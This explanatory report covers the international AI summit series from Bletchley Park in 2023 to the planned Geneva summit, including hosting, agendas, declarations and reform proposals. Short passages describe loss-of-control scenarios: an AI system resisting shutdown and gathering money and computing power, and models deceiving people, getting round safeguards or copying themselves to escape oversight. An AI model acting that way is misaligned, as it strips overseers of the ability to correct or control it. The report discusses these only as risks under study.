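# International AI summits and the response to a rise in existential risk

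## The AI summits and existential risk

The AI summits are a series of international meetings at which governments, AI companies and researchers discuss the dangers and benefits of the most capable AI systems. The British government hosted the first one at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have hosted since, and Switzerland will hold the next meeting in Geneva in June 2027. No treaty founded the series, and a country takes on no legal duties by attending. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) pointed out that no other forum concentrated on the most capable systems.

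In diplomacy, a summit is a meeting of heads of state or government. The AI summits fit that definition only loosely, because ministers, company chiefs, academics and civil society groups attend along with some presidents and prime ministers.

### What some experts fear and others doubt

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass death, whether or not humanity would recover. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe but probably not an existential one, since the survivors could rebuild. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be existential even if most people lived through it. The difference matters to diplomats because a government can accept that AI might cause a catastrophe and still think talk of extinction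 is far-fetched. According to *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023), Sunak pressed other countries before the Bletchley Park meeting to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm".

Both kinds of risk usually come up in connection with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the first meeting, defined frontier AI as models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models". This definition changes as the technology advances, so the models that delegates had in mind in 2023 no longer meet it. The British government also allowed for some narrow systems, which do a single task, if they had dangerous capabilities.

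The introduction singled out misuse and loss of control as the summit's main concerns. Misuse is the simpler of the two. Making a biological weapon or shutting down a power grid takes expertise that few people have. A model that supplied this expertise on request would let more people do these things, including the few who want to kill on a large scale.

Developers try to make AI systems "aligned", so that the systems pursue the aims their makers intended, but the methods are imperfect, and people might be unable to stop a misaligned system that was capable enough. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper from October 2023, distinguished two ways people could lose control of AI. They might hand over more and more control to misaligned systems, or future systems might actively reduce human control. The first could happen through a long run of decisions to let software do a job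 more cheaply, even if no system was hostile. The argument for the second is that a system with almost any aim can pursue it better if nobody switches it off and if it has more money and computing power, so it might resist its operators without malice. Much of the disagreement is about whether real systems would have such stable aims and enough skill to act on them unnoticed.

The UK government recorded in its chair's statement from Bletchley Park that participants found misuse, loss of control and possible leaps in capability "particularly pressing". A sudden leap would leave less time between a first warning and any harm.

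Other experts doubt much of this. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, described loss of control as a risk only in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and acknowledged that some experts think it will never happen. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Lionel Tarassenko, a professor of electrical engineering, objected that extrapolation gives results "often no better than random" and doubted that long-term speculation had much value. His objection applies about equally to anyone who offers a date or a percentage for the end of the world and to anyone who guarantees safety. Sunak's case did not depend on a forecast, since he argued that even unlikely risks deserve attention when the consequences would be so serious.

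Some critics instead dispute which risks should take priority. The Institute for Government (2023), a London think tank, noted a week before the meeting that the plans had drawn complaints about a "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks". Staff of Human Rights Watch, among others, have argued that scientists should work on the harms AI is known to cause. People can hold that view and still think a catastrophe is possible.

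### The Statement on AI Risk

The concern reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* with hundreds of signatures. The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then an academic at the University of Cambridge, had suggested one sentence instead of a long letter so that more people could agree to it. The organisers wanted to make it easier for people to voice such worries and to see how many others shared them.

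Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed the AI extinction statement, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signatories from China included Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Leaders from Meta had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

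The sentence is brief and gives no probability, no date, no account of how extinction would come about and no proposal beyond making the matter a priority. It is good evidence that many prominent people took the risk seriously, but much weaker evidence of how large the risk was. It also provides no baseline for showing later that the risk had grown.

Critics also questioned the motives of signatories who were building the technology they warned about. Some argued that companies gain if the public thinks AI is more powerful than it is. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, objected to hearing such warnings from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". Sunak, by contrast, argued in his October speech that leaders have a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers themselves warn of these risks.

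In 2023, governments already had treaties and standing international agencies for pandemics and nuclear weapons, but they had neither for extinction risk from AI.

### How the British government came to call the first meeting

Governments were already discussing AI before scientists warned of its dangers in the Statement on AI Risk on 30 May 2023. Earlier that month, the leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, agreed at Hiroshima that they wanted a shared approach to AI. On 24 May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). When the statement appeared, Sunak shared it online and wrote that the government was looking at it "very carefully".

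The UK government announced the summit on 7 June, as Sunak visited Washington to meet President Joe Biden. Its press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited the experts' warning of the previous week. It also promoted Britain as a home for AI companies, with news of a European headquarters for the software firm Palantir and a claim that Britain could act "more quickly and agilely" outside the European Union. Fear of catastrophe was a real motive but not the only one, and the experts' warning gave an already interested government a public reason to act.

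Preparation took another 21 weeks. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, opened formal talks in early September, and two representatives of the prime minister, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, began discussions with governments and companies. The organisers kept the event to about 100 participants. They invited China, and Sunak defended the choice in his speech, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power.

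In the same speech he complained that the world had no shared understanding of the risks, and proposed an expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. That proposal led to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that Bengio chairs. The law firm Wiggin's *International AI Safety Report published* (2026) describes its second full edition, which appeared in 2026.

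Britain needed no one's permission to hold the summit, but getting the right people to attend was harder. The Institute for Government noted that the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, confirmed her attendance only on 26 October, six days before the opening. ITPro Today reported that the summit had exposed diverging priorities in London and Washington. Both the United States and China eventually took part.

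### The series from Bletchley Park to Geneva

Four meetings have taken place, and governments have named hosts for two more.

| Date | Place | Official name | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park, United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration; start of the International AI Safety Report |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul, South Korea | AI Seoul Summit | Frontier AI Safety Commitments; agreement to launch a network of AI safety institutes |
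| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris, France | AI Action Summit | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| 16–20 February 2026 | New Delhi, India | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva, Switzerland | Geneva AI Summit | Still to come |
| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | No name yet | Still to come |

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises by AI companies about how they will manage severe risks. Signatories include firms from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AI safety institutes are state bodies that test advanced models, and some have since changed their names. In New Delhi, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced that Geneva would host the 2027 summit and the United Arab Emirates the 2028 one, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*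 (2026). SceneNow's *UAE to Co-Chair 2027 AI Summit With Switzerland & Host 2028 Edition* (2026) reports that the Emirates will also co-chair the Geneva summit.

Only the first meeting was officially called the "AI Safety Summit". People still use that phrase for the whole series, which can mislead others about the later hosts' aims. The French organisers added subjects such as the future of work, innovation and culture. Swiss officials told ThePrint that they chose a name to fit the ideals of inclusivity and neutrality. Their theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, seizing the opportunities of AI and fostering its trustworthy, responsible and safe use.

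A summit's name is a weak guide to its results. Companies made their safety promises at Seoul, for example, after the summits had dropped "safety" from their name. On the wider agenda, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that growth in public engagement should not come at the expense of sustained work on frontier AI.

The gaps between summits have also grown. Six and a half months passed between Bletchley Park and Seoul, nearly nine between Seoul and Paris, and twelve between Paris and New Delhi. The gap between New Delhi and Geneva will be sixteen months. Belfield (2024) had expected a summit every six to twelve months in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

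### Promises and treaties

Governments at these meetings usually produce a declaration, a text that they endorse but that does not legally bind them. A treaty is an agreement that states intend to be binding under international law. Governments negotiate and sign it, and many must then get their parliaments' consent before they can ratify it, which is the step that commits them. If a state breaks a treaty, it commits a legal wrong and the other parties can demand that it stop or make amends, whereas a state that ignores a declaration faces only embarrassment and lost trust.

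Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In a 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues credited this success partly to the protocol's clearly defined scope. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends inspectors to check that states keep their commitments. Belfield would like a comparable international agency for frontier AI, which could grow out of the summits and the network of safety institutes. He also notes that the international regime for nuclear energy took decades to build.

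Governments can agree declarations quickly. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in time for its publication on the summit's first day, less than five months after Sunak had announced the event. No parliament had to vote on it. This speed is a serious advantage when a technology changes within months, and the informality of the summit series helped make it possible. That informality also makes the series less predictable. In July 2026, Velasco and colleagues found that the summits still depended on agendas driven by each host and on an ad hoc secretariat.

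This may be tolerable in ordinary times, but the danger could change between summits. The alarm about AI in September 2026 came seven months after the New Delhi summit and nine months before the Geneva one, during the longest gap in the series so far. No instrument measures existential risk, so any claim that it has risen is a judgement that somebody has to make and others have to believe. If the risk grew, who would notice, who could call a meeting, and what could that meeting decide?

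## Hosts, agendas and participants

A country hosts an AI summit by volunteering. No charter sets out who may host, no members vote on the choice, and no permanent secretariat organises the event. Velasco and colleagues called the process ad hoc in their 2025 memo. The host picks the theme, draws up the guest list and leads the work on the closing text. If AI began to look more dangerous, whether a summit discussed the danger would therefore depend heavily on the host government and what it had already planned.

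### How a summit comes about

Switzerland's preparations for the 2027 summit are a good example because the government announced each step. In practice the Swiss needed funds, time and the agreement of the previous host, India. The Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, offered to host the summit in June 2025 (*Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025). It asked two ministries to start preparing and to work with India, whose own summit was still eight months away. In January 2026 the Council confirmed the offer and said it had secured the money, but it left the final decision to the New Delhi meeting (*AI Summit 2027*, 2026). There President Guy Parmelin met the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, and secured Geneva as the venue.

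The theme came next, in August 2026, about ten months before the opening. A host also has to decide whom to invite and at what level, since a meeting of presidents needs different preparation from a meeting of technology ministers. Meanwhile officials negotiate the closing text. The leading negotiators, called sherpas, are the personal representatives of presidents or prime ministers and do most of the bargaining before the leaders arrive. Velasco and colleagues think the event's prestige helps sherpas press governments and companies for promises to announce at the summit.

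After a summit, the host publishes the results and hands over to the next host. The handover is a weak point because the next host can take up unfinished business or ignore it and, without a standing staff, may not inherit good records of what the previous host did.

### Bletchley Park

The British organisers of the 2023 AI Safety Summit planned to limit it to about 100 people. Matt Clifford, one of the organisers, said this was because of the size of the venue and the need for a tight focus, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). He planned to divide the places roughly between cabinet ministers, company chiefs, academics and civil society. Approximately 150 people attended, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

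The UK government also published a list of the organisations it expected to attend: 27 foreign governments, 40 companies and industry bodies, 46 universities, institutes and civil society groups, and seven international organisations. Besides China's government, the list included the Chinese technology firms Alibaba and Tencent, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. It also included the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against the harm that biased software already does.

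On the first day the delegates met in two rounds of four roundtables. The first round was about risks. Three of its roundtables covered dangers that could become catastrophic: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, and loss of control. The fourth covered AI's effects on society, such as election disruption and inequality. In the second round, delegates discussed what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do.

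No later summit has given severe risk as large a share of its official programme as the 2023 summit did. Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the session on loss of control. The UK government published its summary with the other chairs' conclusions in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), as a record of the discussion and not as British policy. According to the summary, current models did not present an existential risk, but there was not enough evidence to rule one out for future models. It also suggests that greater restrictions might be suitable in the near term, or "potentially even a pause" in some aspects of frontier AI development.

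Participants at the table on society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, described AI as an existential threat to democracy, human rights and fairness. "Existential" in this sense refers to the survival of institutions rather than of the human species. Delegates who said they had discussed existential risk at Bletchley Park could therefore have meant different things.

The second day was smaller. The UK government had announced that the prime minister would gather a small group of governments, companies and experts while Michelle Donelan met her fellow ministers. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants in the prime minister's session as the leaders of ten countries (the G7 members, Australia, South Korea and Singapore) and the European Union, along with ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta,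 Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release.

No Chinese official or company is on that list. Inviting China had already caused a row in London. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) recounts that Liz Truss, a former prime minister from Sunak's own party, wrote to ask him to reconsider the invitation and work with allies instead. China's part in the second day is still a little unclear. Its vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, attended the first day openly but was missing from the group photograph on the second. The Japan Times (2023) reported that his ministry later said he had been at that day's high-level meeting.

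Kontan's *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* reports that Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said some sessions were for "like-minded countries" and that it might not be appropriate for China to join them. The report suggests the silence may also have been because China had not backed the agreement on testing and because Wu was junior to the other people in the room. Vice-President Kamala Harris attended for the United States on the second day.

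Very few critics of the industry were in the smaller room. One was Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*, Kak (2023) told the leaders and executives that they risked entrenching "the dominance of a handful of private actors", several of which were represented in the room.

Delegates also raised proposals that they could not settle in two days. One was to treat some models as dangerous until their developers proved them safe, with "gates" to pass before release. Another was for governments to test models early in training. According to the chair's summary, participants agreed to return to such ideas at the summits in South Korea and France. Neither country was obliged to put them on its programme.

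### Seoul

South Korea and Britain jointly organised the second meeting as a "mini summit". *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes two main sessions. On the first day, President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak co-chaired a video meeting of leaders. On the second day, digital ministers met in person in Seoul, while the South Korean foreign ministry ran a separate AI Global Forum on the same site with mostly the same participants.

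The leaders' session was scheduled for 8.30 to 10 in the evening, Korean time, according to Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*. The Korea Times (2024) listed the guests as the leaders of the G7, Singapore and Australia and the heads of the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and noted that China was not among them. A selected group of companies also joined. According to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* programme, a limited number of participants would report on how they were keeping their Bletchley Park commitments. Ninety minutes might be enough for prepared statements and for approving a text that the sherpas had finished, but it would not be enough to negotiate a difficult one.

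China and the United States took part in the ministers' session the next day. Sources differ on how many other countries did. The programme listed 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. Velasco and colleagues counted the same 28 participants as at Bletchley Park. But the list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), updated three weeks after the event, has only 20 governments. It omits Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, which were on the Bletchley Park list. CSIS also found that attendance was down. The most likely explanation is that the higher figures include countries that were invited or belonged to the scientific panel, while the lower one covers only delegations that came.

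The ministers' session included scientists and civil society groups, among them the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Future of Life Institute and, again, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI.

Yoon added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda of the Seoul summit, making safety one of three subjects. CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that this diluted what had distinguished the first summit. Companies were able to agree the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul despite the short official programme, because negotiators do much of the work in the months before a summit.

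### Paris

Attendance rose above 1,000 at the summit in France, and the French government had expected more than 90 countries to take part. The government named the meeting for "action", which CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* took to mean the adoption of AI.

Preparations for the event covered five workstreams: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's envoy for the summit, led them with an international steering committee. A member of that committee wrote in Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit* that the organisers held regular working groups and issued open calls for ideas. A week of side events in and beyond Paris involved thousands of people from hundreds of organisations. Civil society groups therefore had many more ways to take part than at Bletchley Park, though attending a side event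 is very different from joining governments as they negotiate a text.

Severe risks belonged to the Paris summit's workstream on trust, but even there they received less attention than planned. *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), by the business consultancy DGA Group, reports that the organisers removed panels on AI safety from the official programme at the last minute. They also moved a panel on the findings of the International AI Safety Report to a side event, two summits after governments had commissioned the report. Bengio warned that leaders needed to take the major risks of AI "much more seriously".

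The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the Paris summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by handwringing about safety." He also criticised AI regulation, according to DGA Group. China sent a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, several ranks above the vice-minister it had sent to Britain. Modi co-chaired the summit with Macron, which gave India a head start on preparing the next one. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence institute RUSI, accused the organisers of abandoning the caution of the earlier meetings for "boosterism".

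The United States sent a vice-president to both the Bletchley Park and Paris summits, but an election in between led to nearly opposite messages. Reforming the summits could not prevent this kind of change.

### New Delhi

India opened its summit to the public on a scale that none of the others had attempted. Nearly 300,000 people from more than 100 countries attended, according to Sophia Bekele, a technology entrepreneur who writes about AI governance (*Scientists Have Spoken. Now Who Will Build?*). That figure covers a trade fair and a week of talks, so it is not comparable with the 150 people at Bletchley Park. The political meeting was much smaller. Modi hosted heads of state and government, including Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil and Parmelin of Switzerland, and the chiefs of the leading AI companies spoke.

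The Indian government changed the summit's title again, to "impact", and organised the discussions around seven themes: skills, social inclusion, trusted AI, resilience, science, access to computing resources, and economic development. Severe risks fit best under trusted AI, but that theme also covered more ordinary questions of reliability.

In *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, reports that company executives talked about short timelines to AGI, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, while governments left frontier AI out of their declaration. IAPS also found that the American delegation concentrated on getting other countries to adopt AI, preferably American AI. China called for deeper cooperation on governing AI, but less prominently than it had at the Paris summit.

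Civil society groups tried to influence the agenda from outside. *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* (Bello, 2026) set out proposals from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that had also been active at the three earlier summits.

Judging roughly by the number of themes, safety's share of the programme shrank with each summit. Safety was the subject of the whole Bletchley Park summit, one of three subjects in Seoul, part of one of five workstreams in Paris and part of one of seven themes in New Delhi. New Delhi lasted five days and had far more sessions, so people may well have spent as much time there discussing catastrophe as they did at Bletchley Park. But those discussions were less likely to be between ministers in an official session, and only ministers and leaders can commit a government to anything.

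### The plans for Geneva

According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss cabinet settled the main lines of the next summit on 12 August 2026 and appointed the physicist Fabiola Gianotti as the delegate to carry them out. She was director-general of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, so she has long experience of getting governments to cooperate on science. She is to help shape the summit's positioning, bring in senior people from Switzerland and abroad, and encourage initiatives that could come out of the summit.

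ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost to the Swiss government at nearly 6 million francs. The environment, transport, energy and communications ministry leads the preparations with the foreign and economic ministries. Sponsors may contribute, but the cabinet has ruled that their money must not influence the agenda or the political results. This rule matters because some of the obvious sponsors are also companies under discussion at the summit.

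The summit will take place at Palexpo, an exhibition centre beside Geneva airport. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, the organisers plan a series of events beforehand called "Road to Geneva", open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. The office says the framework is open enough to accommodate rapid developments in AI.

The official plans of August 2026 do not mention frontier AI, loss of control or catastrophic risk. The closest item is the organisers' second priority, the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. The word "use" is too narrow for a government worried about loss of control, which would want to discuss how companies build and test their models. A system could do serious harm before anybody outside the company had used it. The plans can still change, and much could happen in AI in the remaining ten months.

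Some Swiss politicians want the agenda to go further. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the National Council, the lower house of parliament, argued in November 2026 that the summit must produce more than a group photograph. Andrey (2026), in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, called for an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, as already exists for nuclear energy, large banks and dangerous chemical or biological substances. He also wants common standards and independent testing, since manufacturers still largely check their own models. He wants Geneva to follow the example of Basel, the Swiss city where countries have negotiated banking rules for over fifty years. Members of every group in parliament have backed a motion demanding more ambition and the funding to support it. Andrey says the cabinet hesitated at first but now recommends that parliament accept the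 motion.

Others want a more practical summit. Contributors to a consultation described in ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) thought that Switzerland's strength was as a trusted convener, and asked for tools that would remain useful after the meeting. Digital Watch, in *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI*, hopes for a shift away from polarised debates about "doom or blind acceleration". The organisers could please all three by making testing standards the summit's main subject, because reliable tests are useful both to people who fear catastrophe and to people who want a dependable product. Such standards would not settle what governments should do if a model failed a test badly.

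### Small rooms and large rooms

The case for a small meeting is that a chair can get a real answer from each government when only ten attend. When ninety attend, prepared speeches take up most of the time, and any text has to suit so many interests that it tends to become vague. A small meeting can also include the few companies that build frontier models, which know things about their systems that governments do not.

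The weakness of a small group of countries is legitimacy, because people outside it may not accept its right to decide. If an AI system could kill people everywhere, a country with no AI industry has as much at stake as the United States, and its government might reasonably ask why it had no say. Velasco and colleagues quote the standard complaint about "a small club of rich countries making decisions for the rest of the world". The complaint was already common at Bletchley Park. Computer Weekly (2023) reported that trade unions and civil society organisations had widely condemned the summit as a "missed opportunity", partly because it focused on speculative future risks.

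A host can choose the governments for a small meeting in more than one way. On the second day at Bletchley Park, the British chose governments with broadly similar politics. That made it easier to agree on testing, but it left out China, which has some of the world's strongest AI developers. A host could instead choose governments by their ability to affect frontier AI, which would mean including China. Agreement would then be harder to reach but worth more, because a promise to slow down or test a dangerous model means little if a major developer has not made the same promise. In an emergency, the second kind of meeting seems much more useful. No summit so far has included China in an openly announced small session of leaders.

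The rank of participants matters as well as their number. Velasco and colleagues note that some countries have sent heads of government while others have sent junior officials, which can cause tension. A junior official usually has to consult their government before agreeing to anything new. The G20, a group of large economies, addresses this by making clear that it expects heads of state or government to attend.

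### Why hosts want a free hand

There is a good argument for letting hosts shape their own summits. A summit takes money and political effort, and a leader is more willing to commit both to an event that serves national goals. Even Velasco and colleagues, who want more structure, believe that this freedom helped to win high-level commitment, although they add that the determination of the British and French leaders may explain some of that success. If the next host had to follow an agenda written by others, it might leave the invitations to a deputy minister, and other governments might then send officials of the same rank.

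The French organisers also had a case for widening the agenda. According to the Partnership on AI, France deliberately moved from safety towards open innovation, sustainability and international inclusion, which brought in people and organisations that a safety summit would not have reached. AI was already affecting jobs, culture and energy use, and many governments had more to say about those subjects than about the behaviour of future models.

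India made its case in terms of development, presenting its meeting as the first of the series in the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) and choosing a Sanskrit motto that means roughly "welfare for all, happiness for all". A government whose citizens lack doctors and teachers may see more danger in missing out on AI than in its runaway growth. Even the British chair acknowledged in the 2023 summary that AI would affect developing countries, which often have little access to the technology behind it.

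The case for a broad agenda is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. A broad agenda gives more governments a reason to attend, and a government that has attended three summits has contacts and some expertise to draw on if existential risk rises. China also sent a more senior delegation to Paris than to Bletchley Park, although it is unclear whether the agenda was the reason.

But neither case explains why severe risk had to lose its place. The French could have kept the panel on the International AI Safety Report in the main programme and still held every session on culture and work, since a week of events with a thousand participants hardly lacked space. Leaving the panel out was a choice about priorities, which the host was free to make because there were no rules on the agenda.

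### A plan to redesign the series

Velasco, Robert Trager of the University of Oxford and their co-authors published their proposals in January 2025, just before the Paris summit. Henry de Zoete, one of the main authors, had been Sunak's adviser on AI and one of the two lead negotiators for Seoul, and organisers of earlier summits attended a workshop on the draft. Some contributors had an interest in the outcome. Don Wallace, for example, works for Google DeepMind, which would gain a regular seat under the plan.

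The table compares current practice with what they proposed.

| Element | Practice so far | Proposal by Velasco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | A government volunteers | Core countries bid and vote two years ahead, with regions taking turns |
| Staff | Each host uses its own officials | A small team stays on from one summit to the next |
| Participants | The host invites whom it likes | A core group meets on advanced AI, and a wider group on AI in the public interest |
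| Agenda | The host decides | Three successive hosts plan together, and a committee of core countries sets the agenda on advanced AI |
| Calendar | One summit at a time, at irregular intervals | A summit every year, with interim meetings in between |

The plan centres on two tracks. Track 1 would deal only with the most capable systems. Countries would qualify through their AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, experts or regulation. The plan lists 16 possible members, among them the United States, China, India, the European Union and the United Arab Emirates. The leading AI companies would also join, perhaps as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries, and the host could choose its themes. France could have held its sessions on work and culture in Track 2 without affecting the discussion of severe risks in Track 1.

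The proposed planning method comes from the European Union, where three governments that hold the presidency consecutively agree an 18-month programme. The last, current and next hosts of the AI summits would form a similar group, known as a troika. The small permanent team would keep records and provide continuity. At interim meetings, possibly online, ministers and technical experts from the core group would review new science and check progress on earlier promises.

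The paper acknowledges that choosing the "AI-leading" countries is not straightforward and that outsiders may see the result as elitist. It also warns that joint planning by three hosts may leave each of them less able to respond to new developments, and it recommends regular reviews of the programme for this reason. The interim meetings would help by bringing the core group together more often, but the paper presents them as a fixed part of the calendar, not as a way to convene the group in an emergency.

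Under the plan, only core countries could bid to host, and Switzerland is not among the 16 suggested members. Applied as written, the proposal would have ruled out the Geneva summit. Yet it also recommends neutral venues, because these make it easier for rival powers to attend, and few countries fit that description better than Switzerland. To let Switzerland host, the plan would need either a larger core group or a looser hosting rule.

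Eighteen months later, a July 2026 update by Velasco and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the first memo, found real growth in scale and participation. The United Arab Emirates was chosen as the 2028 host about two years in advance, as the first memo had recommended, and its role as co-chair in Geneva resembles part of a troika. In the meantime, the United Nations had set up its own Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva on 6 July, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

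The rest of the plan had made little progress. The update repeats the call for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, joint agenda-setting and technical meetings between summits. These changes would require governments to give up some control over an event that each hopes to use for its own purposes, and no host has much reason to go first. Gianotti and the Swiss cabinet could still try part of the plan without a treaty or a vote, for instance by holding one closed session in Geneva for the countries and companies at the frontier of AI, including both China and the United States.

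## What the governments' declarations say

The host leads work on a summit's closing text, but each government decides whether to endorse it. Governments have endorsed five general texts so far: one at Bletchley Park, two at Seoul (one by leaders and one by ministers), one in Paris and one in New Delhi. None is legally binding, and governments did not agree in any of them to meet again if the danger grew.

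### From "catastrophic" harm to no mention of risk

The first text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), contains the plainest warning. Signatories agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. Before the meeting, Sunak had pressed other countries to accept the word "catastrophic". The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential".

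Governments at Bletchley Park were concerned about misuse and problems of control. They said the dangers are hard to predict because people do not fully understand what AI models can do. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

The promises in the Bletchley Declaration are much weaker than the warning. Signatories resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI, and "as appropriate" leaves every government free to decide that no action is needed. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and national policies to deal with them, though they accepted that those policies might differ. They also said that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. They named safety testing as one way to meet this responsibility but did not ask developers to submit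 anything to anyone, although CSIS summarised the passage as a call to submit models for testing.

The Seoul summit six months later produced two texts, and the leaders' was the milder. That text, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), refers to a "broad range of risks" without describing any severe one. It supports the creation of AI safety institutes and has an annexed statement of intent on cooperation between them.

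The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), issued the next day, went much further. It described two severe risks in more detail than any of the other texts, though it did not use the word "catastrophic". One was a model that gives meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model able or inclined to escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. This is the only work on severe risk in the five texts that had a target date.

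Saqib Bhatti, a UK government minister, also overstated the text when he told the House of Commons on 23 May that countries had "agreed to set thresholds". They had agreed only to work with companies, academics and others on identifying thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals".

Governments then stopped mentioning severe risk. The only danger they named in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) was to "information integrity", through the spread of false or manipulated content. They praised the Bletchley Park and Seoul meetings for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary promises made there, but added no new ones about frontier AI. A footnote limits the statement to civil, not military, uses of AI.

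The Paris statement included practical measures on other subjects. Nine countries launched a platform for AI in the public interest, and signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency. They also reaffirmed their commitment to start a global dialogue and a scientific panel on AI at the United Nations.

The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the New Delhi Declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has published with its list of endorsers. The closest passage is on secure and trusted AI. At Bletchley Park, governments had called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the potential risks, but in New Delhi they wrote that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important".

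In most of the New Delhi text, governments "take note" of documents and initiatives, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging that they exist without promising to act on them. The signatories took note of a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses, a network of scientific institutions and several guides, nearly all of them labelled "voluntary".

| Text | Severe harm | What signatories undertake | Deadline | Next meeting |
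|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Study the risks together, develop national policies, support a research network | None | "Meeting again in 2024" |
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | None described | Support AI safety institutes and cooperation between them | None | Summit in France |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | "Severe risks" from weapons and from loss of human oversight | Work on risk thresholds, share testing practices and data | Threshold proposals before the Paris summit | Mentions the summit in France |
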